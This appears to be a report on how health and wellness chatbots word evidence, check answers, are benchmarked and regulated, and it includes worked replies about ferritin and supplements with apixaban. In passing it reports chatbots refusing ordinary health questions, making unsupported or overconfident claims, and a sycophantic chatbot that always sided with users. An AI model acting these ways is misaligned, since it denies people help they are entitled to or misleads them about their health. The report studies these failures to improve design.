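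Low certainty is also different from evidence of no benefit. After the large VITAL trial, a chatbot can say fairly firmly that vitamin D does little or nothing to prevent fractures in older adults who already have enough of it. It can't say as firmly that magnesium doesn't help sleep, because the trials are too small to rule out a useful effect.

Each GRADE rating applies to one outcome. Evidence that iron tablets raise ferritin could be rated high while evidence that they relieve tiredness is rated only moderate, and a chatbot that used the higher rating for tiredness would overstate the evidence. A high rating for iron also does not show that a particular user is short of it, so the rating is only one part of the case for taking a supplement.

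The main practical problem is that many combinations of supplement, outcome and type of user have no published rating. Even trained raters sometimes disagree. A chatbot could rate the studies itself, but its ratings might be wrong, so the developer would have to test them against experts' ratings before using them to choose the wording.

### What "rare" means to a chatbot

Carefully chosen words help only if readers understand them as intended. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) tested how four chatbots interpret ten words for probability. European Commission guidance gives some of these words fixed meanings when they describe how often a medicine causes a side effect. "Common", for example, means between 1% and 10%. The table compares these meanings with the average estimates from the chatbots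 and from ordinary people in earlier studies.

| Word | European guidance | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Likely | None | 72% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 67.8% |

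The chatbots' estimates were generally closer to ordinary people's estimates than to the official meanings. A side effect that a leaflet calls "rare" should affect at most 10 in 10,000 people, but a user who asked ChatGPT-4o what the word meant could have been led to expect 490.

Jackson and colleagues got those numbers in an experiment that required the chatbots to give a number. When they asked in an ordinary patient's words, ChatGPT and Gemini gave no number about 93% of the time, Grok 76% and Claude 31%. Anxious wording made the odds of getting no number 4.6 times as high and the answers 69% longer, although earlier research suggests that patients prefer numbers.

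For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word, the numbers also changed with how severe the condition was or how anxious the user sounded. A user's anxiety does not affect how often a drug causes a side effect. All four models are now out of date, and newer ones may match the official scale better. But a chatbot does not need to interpret the word if it can look up the figure behind it and write "fewer than 1 in 1,000 people".

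GRADE's wording can cause a similar misunderstanding, because "probably" describes how certain researchers are about an average effect. A user who reads that a supplement "probably lowers the risk of a heart attack" may think it has about a 70% chance of helping them personally, when it might prevent one heart attack among 500 people who take it. A chatbot can prevent this misunderstanding by also giving the size of the benefit.

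### Checking an answer before the user sees it

Developers can run a draft answer through a series of checks. Suppose a chatbot drafts this answer for a tired woman: "Your ferritin of 18 has fallen 10% since spring, which explains your tiredness. Iron will restore your energy."

The software begins by splitting the answer into separate claims, so that a correct number does not make a doubtful conclusion seem credible. In 2023, Min and colleagues tested this approach, called FActScore, on biographies that ChatGPT had written. Wikipedia supported only 58% of the individual claims. An automated version came within about two percentage points of the human raters' score.

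Splitting a sentence into claims can lose the part that overclaims. The woman's ferritin did fall and she is tired, but the claim that one explains the other is doubtful. The software must therefore check that causal claim separately. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) applies a similar idea to a Spanish medical exam. It counts how often a model chose the correct answer but rejected another option for a bad reason. Checking only the final answer would miss these errors.

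The software next searches vetted sources, such as guidelines and systematic reviews, for evidence. This can raise accuracy a great deal, as it did for the chatbot built on Memorial Sloan Kettering's database of herbs. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) describes a clinical assistant that searches curated medical sources. The assistant scored 68% on the hardest 1,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench test, compared with 40–46% for GPT-5 without such a search.

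Those figures come from the assistant's developers, who took GPT-5's score from OpenAI instead of running both systems themselves. In another comparison, DR. INFO scored 72% and OpenEvidence, which also draws on medical literature, scored 49%, so retrieval alone can't explain DR. INFO's high score. Retrieval can fail when it finds an outdated page, such as an article that still uses the abandoned vitamin D target of 30 ng/mL, or when it finds nothing and the model answers from memory.

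The software then compares each claim with the source it cites. Chatbots often fail this check. In 2025, Wu and colleagues used an automated checker called SourceCheckup to test seven language models on 800 medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

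An imperfect checker can still help. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of these but wrongly rejects 10% of the supported ones. It removes 27 unsupported claims and 7 supported ones. Of the remaining 66 claims, 3 are unsupported, so the rate falls from 30% to about 5%.

However, a claim can match its source and still be unsupported, because the source may be a supplement seller's blog. The checker also has to test whether the evidence justifies the strength of the claim's wording and whether the claim fits the people studied. The iron trial by Vaucher and colleagues, in which fatigue also eased with a placebo, supports "iron reduced fatigue in women with low ferritin" but not "iron will restore your energy". A checker that tested only whether the trial was about iron and fatigue would approve both claims.

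Ordinary code can handle the remaining checks better than a language model. It can convert results to one unit and block an answer that gives a normal hematocrit as 0.45 percent. It can use the laboratory's reference interval for the user's age and sex, and withhold an interpretation if the interval is missing. It can also compare a change with the reference change value, which would remove the claim about the woman's ferritin, since a 10% fall is well within normal fluctuation. Using fixed code to compute summaries of wearable data has already prevented arithmetic errors, especially in weaker models.

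Fixed checks catch only the errors that developers anticipated. If the app has the user's sex wrong, the code will apply the wrong interval every time, and an error in its table of limits will affect every user. These checks also cannot determine whether a supplement works, so an answer could pass all of them and still overstate the supplement's benefits.

### What current tests would catch

OpenAI's HealthBench, the best-known test of health chatbots, contains 5,000 conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). A typical conversation has 11 criteria. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. One group of conversations tests how models respond to uncertainty.

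Another language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that criteria carry between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for undesirable behavior. An answer's score is its total divided by the most points it could have earned.

HealthBench can penalize an overconfident recommendation, but only in conversations where a physician wrote a criterion for it. For example, an answer about poor sleep might earn 14 of 20 possible points, or 70%, for sensible advice and good questions, while also promising that magnesium will fix the problem. A criterion that deducts 8 points for unsupported promises would lower the score to 30%, but without one the score would stay at 70%.

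Omissions may affect scores more than overclaiming does. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that one model, Kimi K2.6, lost points on HealthBench mostly by leaving out required content rather than by triggering penalties. Its developers tried a round of training to reduce those omissions, but discarded the result because some answers got much worse even though the average score rose. A model's average score can rise even if some of its answers overclaim more.

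A model's score also depends on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma model to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest conversations. Scores from different graders therefore can't go in the same ranking.

HealthBench Professional, a newer version, contains 525 cases based on questions from clinicians, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The benchmark adjusts scores for length because longer answers can do better in automated grading. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. The 2.5-point gap between the top two is smaller than the change a different grader produced in gpt-oss-120b's score. The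 test also doesn't measure how well these models answer consumers, who are less likely than clinicians to notice an exaggerated claim.

OpenAI also monitors real conversations. In June 2026, it said that the share of health responses with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the share itself, so it is unclear how common these errors still are. A monitor for factual errors may also miss a recommendation that cites a real but very weak study.

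Google's framework for wellness chatbots is a procedure for testing a product, so it has no public ranking of models. Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, developed it alongside a Fitbit assistant that over 13,000 users tried. Human raters, automated raters and people trying to provoke harmful answers judge the product on five principles:

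- **Safety:** how likely and how severe any harm from following the advice would be.
- **Helpfulness:** whether the answer is useful, gives clear next steps and motivates the user.
- **Accuracy:** whether the system understood the question, calculated correctly, invented nothing and agrees with scientific consensus.
- **Relevance:** whether the answer is complete and its claims come from the system's knowledge base.
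- **Personalization:** whether it uses personal data properly, reads well and treats users fairly.

None of the listed measures covers calibration or the strength of the evidence. The check for scientific consensus should catch a claim that most experts reject, such as that a supplement cures diabetes. It might miss an overconfident claim that magnesium improves sleep, because there is no firm expert consensus for the claim to contradict. The helpfulness measures could score the overconfident version higher, because "take magnesium tonight" gives a clearer next step than "the evidence is too uncertain to tell". Winslow and colleagues advise developers to give safety and factual errors the highest priority, but recommending a harmless pill that does nothing might not count as either.

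A more direct test would be to ask a chatbot about the same supplement several times, each time supplying evidence of a different GRADE level, and check whether its wording changed to match. The scoring could follow a rule from a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, in which work containing a serious fabrication gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. Under a similar rule for unsupported promises, the answer about magnesium would score zero. The FDA has proposed testing whether medical chatbots show uncertainty, but most wellness chatbots would not have to take that test.

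## How should a wellness app answer in practice?

An app can handle a question about a user's own health in six main ways, and most products combine several of them.

| Design | Works best when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decline personal advice | A wrong answer could do serious harm and the user can easily see a doctor | People with nobody else to ask get no help |
| Explain without recommending | The user has an appointment coming up and wants to understand a result | The user has to guess what to do in the meantime |
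| Answer only from vetted sources | Good research covers the question | Research often doesn't fit the user's circumstances |
| Give graded recommendations | Experts have rated the evidence | Users may not notice the grading |
| Send the user to a clinician | The result needs an examination or more tests | Needless visits, fees and waiting |
| Let fixed rules decide while the model only talks | Clinicians agree on a rule | The app can't answer questions that no rule covers |

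### Refusing and explaining

Chatbots seldom refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages and counted the answers that declined and gave no useful information. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-4o, an older model, refused 2% of questions in Zulu and none in English.

When chatbots do refuse, they often refuse the wrong messages. One person interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) had told a chatbot that a single drink now made them tired, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Users in that study felt insulted or watched when a chatbot misread them, and they wanted it to ask what they meant before refusing. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that refusals to suggest a remedy depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the health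 complaint, and the researchers often got around these refusals.

A refusal does the most harm to people who can't easily see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, cite a survey in which people without regular primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. But bad answers harm the same people. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries in the Global South. Of 128 conversations the researchers coded for risks, 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice and 56 lacked a needed referral. These shares don't apply to health conversations in general, but they show why answering every question isn't a solution either.

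People act on explanations of their results even when an app recommends nothing. In a survey by the digital health investor Rock Health, reported by Health Populi (2026), 40% of people who had used AI for health questions consulted a health care provider afterwards, 32% tried a new health behavior and 18% adjusted their medications. The published figures don't show how many of those 18% had a doctor's agreement. An app that explains a result should therefore at least name the actions that would be dangerous, such as stopping a prescribed medicine.

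### Vetted sources and graded advice

Apple's study app is the largest test so far of answering only from vetted sources. According to Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026), the answers draw on publications such as *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and the app directs users to health care providers when a question is about a medical issue. The study will run for more than 12 months, with ratings and monthly surveys. The ratings and surveys can show whether people trust and understand the answers, but doctors would have to check whether the answers were right.

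OpenEvidence writes for clinicians, so Apple uses its own technology to put the research into plain language, as ABC News reports. That rewriting could drop a caveat, for example that a trial included only people with a deficiency.

Restricting the sources also makes the app depend on their quality. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave language models false medical evidence and found that the evidence often misled them. None of the 1,600 answers checked was a refusal. An app that uses vetted sources therefore still needs a way to detect retracted trials and outdated guidelines.

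Graded recommendations, worded according to the quality of the evidence, help only if users notice the wording. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about common symptoms. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its wording was tentative. One answer said that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just" eye strain or dehydration. Hedging with a single word was not enough, as 36% of participants judged this bad advice accurate.

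### Clinicians and fixed rules

Chatbots already refer most people to clinicians. Reis and colleagues sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms persisted. Even for low-urgency questions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 mostly told users explicitly to see one. A referral that comes with nearly every answer can't help users decide whether to go. Advice to seek urgent care was more selective. Depending on the model, only 4% to 10% of it went to people with low-urgency questions.

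In the insulin app UpDoc, a fixed algorithm sets the dose and the language model handles the conversation, according to the law firm Steptoe. The app is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text. The company describes UpDoc as the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind to use patient-facing language models, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026).

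The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc allows the company to make certain changes without a new application. After each change, the same inputs must still produce the same dose, and tests must find no errors in converting units. The FDA relied on software documents and usability tests to clear UpDoc as equivalent to an older insulin system. The summary lists no clinical studies and never mentions a language model, so the clearance is weak evidence that UpDoc's conversations are safe. If the model recorded a spoken reading of 115 as 150, a correctly working algorithm would still calculate the dose from the wrong number.

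A wellness app could use the same design for drug interactions, laboratory limits and warning signs, but not for most questions about whether a supplement works, because clinicians have no agreed rule for the code to follow.

### Do disclaimers change what people do?

Some companies rely on disclaimers instead of changing the advice, though disclaimers have become less common. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025, though the 2022 figure comes from a single model. Reis and colleagues' 97% figure is for referrals, not disclaimers, so chatbots may have stopped saying that they aren't doctors but still tell people to see a doctor.

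The most favorable evidence for warnings comes from a small experiment in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021). In it, 32 people asked simulated voice assistants about medication, and the assistants always gave harmful advice. Participants who heard a warning not to act before talking to a physician were much more likely to say they would contact one. But when the assistant first repeated their question correctly, participants were more likely to say they would follow the advice. A chatbot can therefore make a bad answer more persuasive by showing that it understood the question.

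Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent effect of disclaimers on whether participants would seek a second opinion. The share who would ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to almost 90% for answers without one. The answers also differed in accuracy and subject, so the comparison can't isolate the disclaimer's effect.

A much larger randomized experiment suggests that a warning can change people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered participants' trust, but left them about as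 convinced that they were right and no more willing to repair the conflict. The study didn't cover health, but a user who wants to hear that a symptom is harmless may respond the same way.

The warning in Bickmore and colleagues' experiment named an action and came directly after the advice, which may explain why it worked better than a general banner. Both experiments measured what people said they would do. Even a good warning doesn't make unsafe advice acceptable. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about eating disorders and found that some answers began by recommending a specialist, then gave diet advice that was often unsafe.

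### One user, three requests

Suppose a 58-year-old man who feels well uploads a panel of 60 biomarkers. Three results are flagged, about as many as chance alone would produce. One is ferritin, at 380 µg/L against the laboratory's upper limit of 300. He asks what it means.

The better reply in the table begins with questions, because nothing here is urgent and the answers affect the interpretation. The user replies that he hasn't been ill, takes no iron and drinks wine most evenings.

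| Poor reply | Better reply | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| (Asks nothing) | "Have you been ill recently? How much alcohol do you drink? Do you take iron? Has anyone in your family had hemochromatosis?" | Each answer could change the likely cause or the next test. |
| "Your ferritin is dangerously high." | "Your ferritin is 380, a little above this laboratory's limit of 300." | The British Society for Haematology advises referral to a liver specialist for unexplained levels above 1,000. |
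| "You have chronic inflammation." | "Regular alcohol can raise ferritin. So can inflammation, excess weight and fatty liver. Less often, the body is storing too much iron. This result can't show which applies." | It states the common causes first and leaves the diagnosis open. |
| "Stop eating red meat and start turmeric." | "Don't take iron unless a doctor prescribes it. Cutting down on alcohol is worthwhile anyway." | Iron could do harm if he already stores too much. The result gives no reason to take turmeric. |
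| "Retest with us next month." | "Book a routine appointment in the next few weeks. Ask about repeating the ferritin with transferrin saturation, a blood count, liver tests and a test for inflammation." | Another ferritin result alone wouldn't reveal the cause. |

Transferrin saturation helps distinguish iron overload from the more common causes of high ferritin. European and American guidelines suggest genetic testing for hemochromatosis when saturation is above roughly 45% to 50% and ferritin is also high. If his other tests are normal, his doctor might repeat the ferritin test after three to six months. If he has recently been ill, he should wait until he has been well for a few weeks.

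He then asks which supplements he should take and mentions that he is on a blood thinner. When the app asks which blood thinner, he says he takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and that he takes no other medicines.

| Poor reply | Better reply | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| (Asks nothing) | "Which blood thinner do you take, and why? What else do you take, including painkillers?" | Vitamin K interferes with warfarin but not with apixaban. Ibuprofen and aspirin increase bleeding with either. |
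| "Fish oil, turmeric and vitamin C are great for inflammation." | "Nothing in this panel shows that you need a supplement." | He has no confirmed deficiency, and a high ferritin doesn't call for any of the three. |
| "Start with 2 grams of fish oil a day." | "Avoid St John's wort, which can make apixaban work less well. Turmeric, ginkgo, vitamin E and high-dose fish oil may increase bleeding, though the evidence is weaker." | The US label for apixaban warns against St John's wort. In trials, high doses of fish oil also led to more atrial fibrillation. |
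| (Doesn't mention the ferritin result) | "Leave out high-dose vitamin C until a doctor has explained your ferritin." | Vitamin C increases iron absorption, which matters if he has iron overload. |
| "As always, check with your doctor." | "Show a pharmacist the label before you start anything. Keep taking apixaban as prescribed." | It names a person he can see without an appointment. Stopping apixaban would raise his risk of a stroke. |
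| (No warning signs) | "Get emergency care for bleeding that won't stop, black stools or a hard blow to the head." | These can't wait for a pharmacist or a routine appointment. |

If he already takes St John's wort, the app should tell him to call his pharmacist or doctor that day, before changing anything. Fixed code should select the interaction warnings from a maintained database, because a language model could leave one out.

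Over the following days he asks whether the ferritin result means cancer. The table shows replies to his fifth question, after he has told the app that nothing has changed.

| Poor reply | Better reply | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| (Asks nothing) | "Has anything changed since you last asked, such as weight loss without trying, drenching night sweats, a new lump, or blood in your urine or stool?" | A new symptom would change his risk. Asking again doesn't. |
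| "Don't worry, it's definitely not cancer!" | "Then the answer is the same as before. Cancer is an unlikely reason for a ferritin of 380 in someone who feels well, but this app can't rule it out." | It is honest about the uncertainty and doesn't vary from day to day. |
| "High ferritin does occur in leukemia, lymphoma and liver cancer, though." | "Asking again can't make the answer more certain. Your follow-up tests can tell you more." | A list of cancers adds nothing he can use and gives him more to fear. |
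| "Would you like a list of early symptoms to check for?" | "Would you like to write down one question for your appointment, and leave it until then?" | Checking himself for symptoms could become another habit that keeps the worry going. |
| (Doesn't mention the worry) | "If the worry keeps coming back, tell your doctor about that too. Treatment can help." | Health anxiety is treatable, and his doctor may not know that he has asked five times. |

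If he reported weight loss, night sweats or a new lump, the app should advise him to see a doctor within days. If he reported black stools or heavy bleeding, it should tell him to get emergency care at once. He should also report blood in his urine promptly, since US urology guidelines advise doctors to investigate it even in patients on blood thinners. The app must check for such changes each time, because a worried person can also become ill.

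The better reply depends on access to his earlier conversations, and it follows therapists' reasoning about reassurance, which no trial has tested with chatbots.

### Where better answers collide with the wellness rules

The better reply about ferritin would probably take the app outside the FDA's wellness policy, because the reply compares the result with a clinical limit, names fatty liver and iron overload, and suggests specific tests. The advice about apixaban probably would too, because it concerns treating a disease. Under the FDA's limits for wellness notifications, the app could say little more than that a reading was outside the range for wellness use and that seeing a health professional may help.

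The man couldn't tell from that message how soon to go, and he wouldn't know to avoid iron. He would probably also paste the result into a general chatbot, which might begin with a list of cancers. The vague message at least wouldn't frighten him by naming a disease. But it might not protect the maker, because the FDA wrote those limits for noninvasive sensors, not blood tests.

The maker could try to stay within the policy by showing every user the same general article on ferritin. That works less well if the app picks the article because of his result, since the choice is a kind of interpretation. The maker could instead pay clinicians to review each reply, which would make the advice safer but slower and more expensive, and would not automatically settle the software's status. Or it could seek authorization for a narrow function, as UpDoc did. A company that wants its app to give the better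 replies should plan for device regulation from the start, because avoiding regulation by leaving out the causes and the urgency would remove the most useful parts.

### What to test before release

Google's experience with its Fitbit assistant supports releasing such an app in stages. Winslow and colleagues first tested it on 385 realistic questions and a separate set of 19,490 designed to provoke bad answers. The later release to volunteers revealed problems that early testing had missed. The researchers preferred yes-or-no questions for human raters, which produce more consistent judgments than rating scales.

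Testers should ask each high-risk question many times and in different words. If the question about blood thinners gets no dangerous answer in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 100 dangerous answers for every 10,000 people who ask.

**Long conversations.** A tester can mention a blood thinner in the first message and ask about supplements 40 messages later, or in a new conversation the next week. Google's system doesn't use saved memories past their expiry date. Expiry dates suit training goals, but an app that lost the record of a blood thinner could recommend something dangerous.

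Tests should cover both triage errors, using pairs of cases that differ by one fact, such as a ferritin of 380 versus 1,380, or the presence of black stools. The maker should report under-triage and over-triage separately.

The app's maker can test whether sales goals influence its advice by running the same questions with the shop and sales instructions switched on and off. Suppose the app recommends a supplement in 12% of runs with them off and 30% with them on. The medical evidence is the same in both cases, so the extra 18 percentage points come from the sales setup.

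Ordinary people should also use the app on their own before release, because simulated patients predicted real users' behavior poorly in the Oxford-led trial.

### What to monitor afterwards

The maker should repeat all these tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the sources. It should also track how often the app refuses, refers users and recommends products in each language. A sudden change in any of these rates may reveal a problem before anyone complains.

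Every answer should have a button for reporting harm. A useful report would include the model version and, with the user's permission, the conversation and the data the app gave the model. Doctors could not fully reconstruct the bromide case because they never saw the chat. A clinician who doesn't work on sales should review serious reports within a day and have the authority to switch off a feature.

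User reports will miss many injuries, so the maker should also contact a random sample of users a few weeks after the app answers their questions about a flagged result or a medicine. The maker should decide before release which findings would make it withdraw the feature, because it will have less money and reputation at stake then.
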